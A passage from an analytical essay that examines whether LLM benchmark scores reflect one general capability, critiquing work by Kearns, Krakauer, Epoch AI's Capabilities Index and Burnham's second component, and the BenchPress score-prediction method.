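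Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, nevertheless argues that the general factor is mainly a stand-in for size. This Oxford master's thesis uses a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 4,395 models and 19 multiple-choice tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, tracking objects as they change places, and recognising a shape from the code that draws it. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve predicting a model's score from its parameter count, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

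That fall is about as large as it should be. If size explains the same share *s* of the variation in two tasks that correlate at *r*, the partial correlation simplifies to

(*r* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

A fall from 0.64 to 0.48 corresponds to *s* = 0.31. Kearns's curves explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in individual tasks, so 31% is a reasonable middle value. Size alone would then produce a correlation of about 0.31 between tasks, a little under half of the observed 0.64. Size is an important cause of the general factor in these data, but the factor is more than a proxy for size.

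Parameter count is also a crude measure of scale because it ignores the amount and quality of the training text, both of which can make a model better at everything. Many models on the leaderboard are also adapted from the same few originals. If an original is unusually good for its size, the models adapted from it probably are too, on most tasks. Kearns removed only models with incomplete results, so some of the remaining 0.48 may reflect a few good and bad model families. All 19 tasks also come from one multiple-choice benchmark, so general skill at answering multiple-choice questions would raise the correlations too.

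### The structured capabilities model

Subtracting a curve from each task treats size as a nuisance. Kearns's main proposal, the structured capabilities model, treats it as a cause of capabilities, which in turn cause the scores. It starts from an ordinary factor model:

score = loadings × capabilities + error

Nothing in this equation refers to size. If size affects every score, the largest factor will therefore tend to absorb its influence. Kearns adds a second equation, which makes each capability depend on size:

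capability = *w* × log(parameters) + remainder

Each capability has its own slope *w*, so one can grow quickly with size while another grows slowly. Two models of equal size can still differ in a capability because of the remainder.

The next step deals with the limits of the scale. Scores on multiple-choice questions start near the level of random guessing and cannot exceed 100%, so they rise along an S-shaped curve as ability grows. Kearns straightens the curve by replacing each score *B* with

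log((*B* − *c*) / (1 − *B*))

where *c* is the expected score from guessing. (Two more constants for each task shift and stretch the result.) With five answer options, *c* is 0.2. A score of 60% is halfway between guessing and perfection, and it becomes log(0.4/0.4), or 0. A score of 90% becomes about 1.9 and a score of 95% about 2.7. On the new scale, moving from 90% to 95% counts for three times as much as moving from 60% to 65%. Kearns then estimates the loadings, slopes and errors together, choosing the values that make the observed scores most likely. Parallel analysis of the raw scores had suggested using five factors.

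When Kearns fitted an ordinary factor model to the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the explained variation and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. In the structured model, no factor dominates in this way, and the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns takes this to show that the general factor was illusory and that including model size revealed this.

A comparison in the thesis undercuts this reading. Kearns also fitted a model to the straightened scores without a term for size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same shares as when size was included. So straightening the scores broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. Size still explained 38%, 55% and 42% of the variation in the three new factors. The model also lets its factors correlate, so a general ability could still underlie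 them, as it could the three factors of Burnell and colleagues.

It also isn't clear that the new factors are different kinds of ability, because sorting the tasks by difficulty would give much the same groups. One factor covers simple counting and parsing and already improves in fairly small models. Another covers sarcasm and common-sense reasoning about causes and improves at larger sizes. The third covers tasks with many steps and appears mostly in the largest models.

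Kearns also tested whether the capability estimates carry over to new tasks. Kearns held out one task at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of models to learn how those capabilities relate to scores on the held-out task. Kearns then predicted how the strongest 20% would score on it. The table shows the average squared error of these predictions across the 19 tasks, on the straightened scale.

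| Basis for the prediction | Average error | Average error without the "temporal sequences" task |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between their averages could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task. Both methods use a model's results on other tasks to predict its result on a new one, and both predict it far better than parameter count does. If the common factor were only a proxy for size, knowing those other results should have helped very little.

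### Removing release date

Krakauer adjusts for release date instead. His table covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025, but more than half of its cells are empty. The main analysis uses five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science, and only 19 models have scores on all five. For each benchmark, he fits a straight line to scores by release date and keeps only each model's distance above or below the line. The slopes were steep, ranging from 9 percentage points a year in general knowledge to 34 in competition mathematics.

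After the adjustment, the first principal component's share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations remained positive, with an average of 0.71, and parallel analysis still kept only one component. With nearly equal weights, a 90% share implies an average correlation of about 0.87 before the adjustment. (Krakauer compares 0.71 with 0.82, his average for a set of eight benchmarks.) By the formula used for size above, a fall from 0.87 to 0.71 means that release date explained about 55% of the variation in each benchmark, which is within the range he measured. Date alone would have produced a substantial correlation, but models that scored higher than expected for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others too. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) made the same kind of adjustment for frontier models in 2026, and the first factor's share of the shared variation fell from 74.5%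 to 59.6%.

The 77% could be too high or too low. Krakauer observes that progress sped up around mid-2024, which a straight line can't fit, so some of the shared trend stays in the residuals and raises the correlations. But the adjustment also removes any real gains in general ability over time, which would lower them.

A simpler check is to look only at models released within a few months of each other. Krakauer had scores on all five benchmarks for seven models from April to September 2024, and the first component also accounted for 77% of the variation among them. When he shuffled the scores at random, the share exceeded 58% only one time in twenty. Seven models is a small sample, but release date can't easily explain a general factor among models released so close together.

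### Whether the general factor has declined

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds that benchmark scores are less strongly correlated among newer models. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the second of his four generations of models to 64% in the last. In his view, developers all relied on larger models and more data until early 2024, and then began to specialize. If so, a general factor in older models would be weak evidence for one in current models.

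The first check on this claim is sample size. The last column of the table gives the 95% margin of error for a single correlation, given its size and the number of models in the group. Averaging the six correlations among four benchmarks narrows the margin only slightly, because all six come from the same few models.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component | 95% margin for one such correlation |
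|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | too few models to calculate |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | −0.05 to 0.96 |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | −0.91 to 0.98 |

The margins overlap almost completely. With four models, an average correlation of 0.43 is compatible with both a very strong general factor and none. Krakauer's shuffled data support the same conclusion. Random scores for seven models on four benchmarks gave a first component that explained at least 64% of the variance one time in twenty, and this would happen more often with four models.

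Krakauer also reports a second component of size 1.88 in the last group, which he takes as a sign that a new dimension had appeared. That figure must be too large, because the sizes of the components in a table of four benchmarks add up to 4, and a first component of 64% takes up 2.56, leaving at most 1.44 for the others. His figures for the second and third generations are also slightly higher in this table than in his appendix, and the same correction would reduce 1.88 to about 1.41. Shuffled scores for seven models produced second components of at least 1.51 one time in twenty.

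Krakauer puts more weight on the fall between the two middle generations, from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks, with seven models in each generation. He argues that release date cannot explain the fall, because models released within six months of one another have almost no trend in common. But the earlier generation spanned thirteen months of rapid improvement, compared with six months for the later one, so a shared trend had more time to raise its correlations. A statistical test for a break in early 2024 gave a low *p*-value (0.004), but each value in the tested series was calculated from all the models released up to that point, and Krakauer warns that this overlap violates the test's assumptions.

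Range restriction could produce the same pattern. A correlation of 0.90 means that the general part of the scores has nine times the variance of the part specific to each benchmark. For a correlation of 0.73, the ratio is 2.7 to 1. If the benchmark-specific variance stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.90 to 0.73 if the standard deviation of general ability among models shrank by about 45%, and to 0.43 if it shrank by about 70%.

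Shrinkage that large is plausible. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the middle generations, which left less room for models to differ at the top. On Krakauer's 0-to-100 scale of general ability, models in the earlier of these two generations ranged from 0 for Llama 2 to at least 58 for GPT-4. Two of the four models in the last generation, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, scored 100. Krakauer doesn't report the spread within each generation, so we can't tell from his paper how much of the decline this shrinkage explains. Developers may well have begun to specialize in 2024, but these data could look the same if they hadn't.

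### What survives the adjustments

A general factor remains when Kearns removes parameter count and when Krakauer removes release date, but neither removes both. Kearns did not adjust the leaderboard scores for date, and Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of his 39 models. Release date may therefore explain part of the 0.48 that remained in Kearns's data, and model size may explain part of the 0.71 in Krakauer's.

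To produce a correlation of 0.48 alone, any other single cause would have to account for 48% of the variation that remains in each of Kearns's tasks after model size and release date are removed. For Krakauer's benchmarks, the figure is 71%. A general ability that some developers are better at producing could have an effect that large. So could the quality of the training data or the money a developer spends on preparing a model for every kind of test, since two models of the same size and date can differ greatly in both.

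## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its second dimension

A general ability and broad preparation for tests would both leave a large common factor after adjustments for size and date, but the remaining differences between models might help tell them apart. If one ability drives every score, models at the same overall level should have similar results on every benchmark, whereas models whose developers train each skill separately should show different strengths. Epoch AI has looked for such differences in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

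### How the index is built

Benchmarks wear out quickly, which makes it hard to compare models several years apart. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and recent models would all score near 100% on many older tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. (Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its researchers are among the authors.) Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

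score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.97, and 1/(1 + *e*^−0.97) is 0.72, so the model should score 72%. WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so the same model should score 59%. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 points of capability for ARC-AGI and about 35 for WeirdML.

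The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all estimated from benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A computer adjusted all 253 estimates together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. For example, if models that solve half the problems on an older test usually fail a newer one completely, the newer test must be harder, and a model with a good score on it must be stronger than one with a middling score on the older test.

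The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. So would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit for the scale. Ho and colleagues did this by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues placed those two models about 0.84 units apart, so one unit in their paper equals about 24 points on the current scale.

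The current version of the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI drops models with fewer than four scores and takes each model's best result on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. It also corrects for random guessing and for known errors in the questions. For instance, the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so Epoch AI treats 57% as the highest possible score on those tiers.

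### What a single number leaves out

The formula assumes that one number describes a model, so the evidence for a general factor has to come from how well its predictions fit, not from the existence of the index. Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation among models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

Models with the same index can have quite different benchmark results. In figures Epoch AI published from an earlier fit, Falcon-180B had an index of 114.0 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had 113.6. Falcon solved 54% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, while the Qwen model, which was a year newer and far smaller, solved 84%. The gap was narrower between two stronger models with indices close to 140.5. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning scored 69% on a competition mathematics benchmark and 7% on FrontierMath,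 while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 77% and 11%.

Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its field. Suppose five benchmarks all have a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 90% on one and 20% on each of the other four. The best single prediction for all five is the average, 34%, which corresponds to an index of about 133, whereas the 90% score alone would have given 162.

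Ho and colleagues also left out systems built for a single benchmark, such as the many agents that combine a model with software tailored to SWE-bench Verified. Those systems seldom have scores on other benchmarks, and including them could distort the index. But they are also the clearest examples of high scores on one benchmark without broader capability. The single dimension therefore looks strong partly because the table contains mostly general-purpose models.

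In the paper, Ho and colleagues tested directly for benchmark gaming. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading laboratories had publicly reported a score on it. They then estimated each model's capability twice, once from nine such benchmarks and once from ten others, all created in 2024 or later. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, about three points on the current scale. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size (the average *p*-value was 0.22).

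This result is weaker evidence against the charge of narrow training than it appears. If training on tasks similar to a benchmark's raised every model's results on that benchmark by the same amount on the logistic scale, the fit would give the benchmark a lower difficulty and leave the models' estimated capabilities unchanged. At most, the test can detect inflation that varies between models. A laboratory can also train on tasks that resemble a benchmark without reporting a score on it.

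### The relation to METR's time horizons

Ho and colleagues compared the index with a measure that wasn't among its inputs at the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times how long people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the human working time of the tasks it completes half the time. The researchers used about 60% of the models that had both measures to fit a formula, and checked it on the rest:

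time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65 in the paper's units, should have a horizon of about three hours. Each doubling of the horizon takes 0.19 units, or between four and five points on the current scale.

The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Some benchmarks did much worse. SWE-bench Verified predicted the horizons less accurately than assigning every model the average would have, even though both concern software. The index's better performance is unsurprising, because an index averages out the peculiarities of single benchmarks.

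But both measures rise steadily with release date, so the 85% doesn't show how well the index would predict the horizons of models released in the same month. Epoch AI has since added METR's horizons to the index's inputs, along with GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two benchmarks based on paid work. Agreement between the current index and any of the three is therefore no longer an independent check.

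### Epoch's correlation study

The case for a single index rests on how closely benchmarks agree about the order of models. In the study that found a median rank correlation of 0.73, Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. (Its account is not consistent. The summary mentions 17 benchmarks and the description of the analysis 15, and the analysis also gives the last two figures in reverse order. The order used here fits its conclusion that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.)

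If these medians held for every pair and behaved like ordinary correlations, 68% of the variation in a benchmark's scores would come from something common to all benchmarks. Another 11% would come from something common only to the benchmark's category, such as coding or mathematics, and the remaining 21% would be specific to the benchmark or due to chance. The share common to all benchmarks would then be about six times as large as the share common only to a category.

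Epoch AI warns that the range of release dates strongly affects these correlations. METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

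The study does not adjust for date, and doing so could change the result considerably. In Krakauer's data, release date explained about 55% of the variation in each benchmark. If the same were true here, date would account for 55 of the 68 percentage points that all benchmarks share, leaving 13, barely more than the 11 that belong to a category. The real effect of date is probably smaller, because many of Epoch AI's benchmarks cover a shorter period than Krakauer's. Still, until someone removes the effect of date, the closeness of 0.68 and 0.79 is weak evidence of how far skills carry over between fields.

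The correlations may also rest on small samples, since Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, a rank correlation of 0.9 or stronger, in either direction, occurs by chance about one time in twelve. The median over a hundred or more pairs is steadier than any single correlation, but less steady than it would be if the pairs were independent, because the same few models appear in many of them. The models aren't a random sample either, since people tend to test the ones that interest them.

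### Burnham's second component

In late 2025, Greg Burnham analyzed the same collection of scores for Epoch AI, looking for further dimensions. He kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Principal component analysis needs a complete table, so he filled each gap with the average score of the five most similar models, weighted by similarity.

The first principal component captured about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive. Graduate-level science questions had the largest weight, 0.30, and several coding and mathematics benchmarks had weights nearly as large. By the formula for equal correlations, a share of one half implies an average correlation of no more than about 0.5. That is much lower than the median of 0.73 in the correlation study and close to the figure for human cognitive tests. Burnham's more varied benchmarks and the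 shorter span of release dates may explain some of the difference.

Burnham then used parallel analysis to compare the components with those in random tables. The first was far above the threshold, the second was on the borderline, and the rest were no larger than chance would produce. These seven benchmarks account for more than 80% of the second component:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
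|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Tasks in a simulated office | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating desktop software | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating desktop software | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest FrontierMath problems | −0.26 |

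Burnham at first described this as being good at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said it was simply Claude, and Burnham named the dimension "Claudiness". The five models with the highest scores on it were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest scores were all from OpenAI, so the dimension could equally be described as a contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI models.

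The second component shows only relative strengths. Because the first component has positive weights on every benchmark, any later component must have some negative weights to be uncorrelated with it. A high score on the second component therefore means that a model is better at agentic tasks and worse at vision than its overall level would suggest, not that training for agentic tasks damaged its vision. The evidence about mathematics is especially limited, because only one mathematics benchmark has a large weight, and models at the time could solve few of its problems.

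Filling in missing scores may also have strengthened the pattern. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, a missing Claude score becomes an average of Claude scores, and the family looks more uniform than it is. The component was already borderline, and the threshold was too low unless the random tables had the same gaps and Burnham filled them in the same way. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern without filling any gaps. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse.

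Treating everything after the second component as noise is also a problem because a component can stand out only if several benchmarks share something. If a developer trained a model on tasks resembling one benchmark, and the skill carried over to nothing else, only that benchmark's score would rise, and this analysis could not distinguish the gain from chance. About half of the variation lies outside the first component, and most of that also lies outside the second. Some of the remainder is surely measurement error, but it would also include any skills specific to a single benchmark.

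A later analysis, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each model separate abilities in abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. These four abilities predicted held-out scores better than a single index did. But only 6% of the table of scores had any data, and repeated runs gave different axes until the analysts added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. The analysis also included people, who do very well on abstract puzzles and badly on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. Some of the need for extra dimensions therefore comes from differences between people and models.

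### Deep or contingent

Burnham mainly wanted to know why one dimension captures so much, and he distinguished a deep explanation from a contingent one. In what he calls the deep world, developers can only raise the one underlying ability. In the contingent world, work on one ability never helps another, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

The history of AI has examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

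Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation, but the Claude pattern makes Burnham lean slightly toward the contingent one. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models led in that area but were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham reasons that if coding and mathematics depended on one ability, models that excelled at coding should also have excelled at mathematics.

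He calls this weak evidence and thinks developers' spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence. But he acknowledges that the spending fits both explanations too, because training in specialised environments might also improve performance elsewhere. He suggests testing whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no model has been trained for correlate with scores on the others, though it is hard to know what counts as unusual when developers keep their training data secret.

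The Claude pattern rules out the deep world as Burnham defines it, because in that world a developer couldn't make a lopsided model. But few people hold so strict a view. A general ability combined with some specific skills would also produce lopsided models, and so would mutualism or overlapping elements. The contingent explanation doesn't clearly predict what Burnham found either. If developers trained many skills separately and had different priorities, we would expect several strong components after the first. He found one, and it was borderline, though developers who copied one another's priorities could also have produced that result.

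His argument also depends on how much work Anthropic did specifically on mathematics, which outsiders don't know. In Epoch AI's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7% of the problems in OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics benchmark, in June 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 78% in September 2025 when allowed to reason at length. If Anthropic did little specific work on mathematics, much of this improvement carried over from other training, which favours the deep explanation. If it did a lot, Claude's relative weakness in mathematics doesn't show what happens when a developer neglects a field.

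Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which allow a partial check on newer models. For each index, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. A model's mathematics and software scores also count toward its general index, so the gaps between the indices somewhat understate how uneven the model is.

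Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applies these indices to successive Claude models. Claude has kept its advantage in software through most generations, including recent ones. Its weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics indices of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general indices, closer than those of earlier models. The lasting advantage in software makes it unlikely that Burnham's pattern was an artifact of filling in missing scores.

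The change in mathematics doesn't favour either explanation. Anthropic may have started to put more work into mathematics, as the contingent explanation would suggest, or its work on other skills may have begun to help mathematics more. The change could also come from the measurement, because strong models now score close to 100% on some mathematics benchmarks, which makes differences between them hard to detect, and Epoch AI will calculate a domain index from as few as two benchmarks. The indices also can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software for models in general, because Epoch AI scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

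One point is a small gap. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so one point is less than a month of progress. Even with a gap of several points, a new Claude model would be better at mathematics than most models from the year before.

Which explanation is right matters more for forecasts than for the index. If the contingent explanation is right, Burnham argues, developers can keep raising every score as long as they can afford the data and computing power, but they have to pay for each improvement. A slowdown in investment would then slow progress in every field at once. If the deep explanation is right, improving one skill would also improve some of the others without extra spending.

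### The objection about units

Comparing scores in points assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* accepts that the index can put models in a sensible order, but denies that the distances between them measure anything apart from the method's assumptions.

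The distances come from the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the steps from 27% to 50%, from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% each count as one unit of capability. On a straight line, the last step would be about two-thirds as large as the others. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with limits at 0% and 100%. It fitted the scores just as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, so the data can't determine which set of distances is right.

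Intuition is no better guide to the size of the gaps between models. In a version of the fit that included older models, GPT-4 scored about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 scored about 1 unit above GPT-4, although many people found the second step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the estimates for older models unreliable. The essay instead argues that the sizes of these intervals never measured anything real.

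This part of the objection barely weakens the evidence for a general factor, because the correlation study uses only the order of the models. In the essay's analysis, the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of models by index. The objection matters more for claims about speed, including the estimate that one point corresponds to less than a month.

The essay also argues that benchmarks depend on the models they measure. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the current leading models, and they choose subjects in which they expect or fear progress. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The index began to rise faster at around the same time. Part of that acceleration could come from a change in what the index measures, since adding tests that suit the newest models gives more weight to their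 strengths in the general dimension.

The author checked whether the benchmarks had changed and found that those from 2024 onward had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. METR's time horizons also began growing faster in 2024, but this may not confirm the acceleration, because it happened at about the point where models moved from the very short tasks in METR's test suite to a separate set of longer ones. The author calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the same figures would appear if models really had improved faster and the newer benchmarks happened to be steeper.

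The choice of benchmarks affects the general factor as well as its rate of growth. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and developers have the most reason to train for the widely used ones. If laboratories and benchmark designers concentrate on the same few subjects, the first component will mostly describe progress in those subjects. A general index can also largely miss a subject. The pool contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cybersecurity index.

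## Predicting benchmark scores that were never run

Most of the analyses so far summarise existing scores, and a flexible enough summary can fit almost any table. Hiding some scores and predicting them from the rest is a harder test. Kearns did this for tasks within one benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, did it for 133 benchmarks of many kinds, and their results are the strongest statistical form of the reply to Sutskever.

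Developers now report scores on 40 or more benchmarks with a major release, and they run the same benchmarks many times during training. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who work at Microsoft Research, wanted to know how many of those runs a developer could skip. They call their prediction method BenchPress.

### The score matrix

Zeng and Papailiopoulos started from the official pages of a few recent models, looked up every other model those pages mentioned, and added scores from public leaderboards. This gave them 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but scores for only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. They merged near-duplicate versions of models and benchmarks, because predicting one version from another would be too easy. Then they kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8.

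The final matrix covers 133 benchmarks and 84 models from 13 developers. Its 2,604 scores fill 23.3% of the cells. The models date from January 2024 to April 2026. Seventy of the benchmarks test mathematics, coding or agentic tasks.

Some closely related benchmarks remained separate after the merging. The matrix has three versions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The public dataset, *benchpress score matrix*, also lists two benchmarks made from the same 198 freelance coding tasks, one scored as a percentage and the other in dollars. Overlaps like these make the average prediction look a little better than it would for unrelated benchmarks.

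### How BenchPress fills a gap

Matrix completion estimates a table's missing entries from patterns in the known ones. BenchPress first makes the scale more linear, much as Kearns did, by replacing each percentage score *s* with its logit, the natural logarithm of *s*/(100 − *s*). A score of 50% becomes 0, and 80% becomes 1.39. BenchPress leaves ratings that aren't percentages unchanged.

Next, BenchPress standardises each benchmark by subtracting the average of the models' transformed scores and dividing by their standard deviation. After this step, 0 means an average result on any benchmark, and 1 means a result one standard deviation better. The prediction for model *m* on benchmark *b* is then

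overall level + offset of *m* + offset of *b* + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

The offsets measure how far the model's average and the benchmark's average lie from the overall level. Standardising has already set the overall level and every benchmark's average to zero, so in practice only the model's offset matters. The last two terms are the two-factor correction, which uses two numbers for each model, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and two weights for each benchmark, *v*₁ and *v*₂.

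Suppose a model has scores on benchmarks A, B and C, and we want to predict its score on D. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Benchmark | Model's score | Logit | Average logit, all models | Standard deviation | Standardised score | Weights *v*₁, *v*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1.39 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1, 1 |
| B | 60% | 0.41 | −0.07 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0, −2 |
| C | 50% | 0.00 | −0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −1, 1 |
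| D | unknown | | −0.85 | 0.85 | | 0.5, 1 |

The model's offset is its average standardised score, 0.8. Subtracting it leaves 0.3 on A, −0.2 on B and −0.1 on C. Setting *u*₁ to 0.2 and *u*₂ to 0.1 reproduces all three remainders. On A, for example, 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3.

For D, the correction is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, so the predicted standardised score is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. Multiplying by D's standard deviation and adding its average gives a logit of 0, which is a score of 50%. The offset alone would have given 46%.

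In the real matrix, the benchmark weights are unknown, so BenchPress estimates them together with the models' numbers. It starts with random weights and finds the best *u*₁ and *u*₂ for every model. It then holds those numbers fixed and finds the best weights, repeating the two steps until the estimates settle. A small penalty on large values keeps it from fitting noise, and the final prediction is the average over ten random starts.

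### How many factors the matrix needs

To choose the number of factors, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a simpler completion method with no separate offset for each model. It predicted hidden scores best with two factors, and more factors made the errors larger. They then removed the 17 newest models and predicted each one's remaining scores from the older models and part of its own scores. Two factors were again best on the logit scale, but one, two and three factors did about equally well on the original scale.

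They also looked at complete parts of the matrix, those with no missing scores, where the first two components always explained more than 90% of the variation. This second result is weak evidence because the complete parts are tiny. The one with the most benchmarks covers 13 benchmarks but only six models. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so the two largest components would explain at least 40% of the variation whatever the scores were.

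Some larger tables need more factors. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) combined nine leaderboards into a table of 118 models and 114 benchmarks, and needed eight components to explain 90% of the variation. Two were enough for the 57 subjects of MMLU, with 5,452 models. The number of factors depends on how varied the benchmarks are, and two may also be the most that a matrix with so many missing scores can support.

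### How accurate the predictions are

BenchPress predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. Guessing each benchmark's average gave a median error of about 10, and using only the model's average standing gave about 8. Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the test on tables they built from two independent collections of scores, HELM and Every Eval Ever. The median error was 2.9 points on both. Guessing each benchmark's median gave 4.1 on HELM and 7.0 on Every Eval Ever.

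Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the scores. Running the same test twice can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and using different testing software can change it by more than 5. A median error of 4.6 points is therefore close to the best any method could do with these data.

But half of the predictions have errors larger than the median, and BenchPress needs a range about 27 points wide to cover the true score 90% of the time. It is better at ranking models, and correctly ordered 92% of pairs whose true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points.

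This accuracy is good evidence for a common factor, but the contingent explanation predicts about the same improvement. In the earlier budget example, where training one skill never helps another, three-quarters of the variance in each score came from the developer's budget. A model's scores on many other benchmarks reveal that budget almost exactly, and knowing it halves the standard deviation of the prediction error. BenchPress also cut the error roughly in half, from 10 points to 4.6.

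The same goes for model size and release date, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't adjust for. The matrix includes models with about 1 billion parameters and one with 1.6 trillion. A few scores are enough to tell whether a model is small and old or large and new, and that alone makes the model's other scores easier to predict.

### Five scores for a new model

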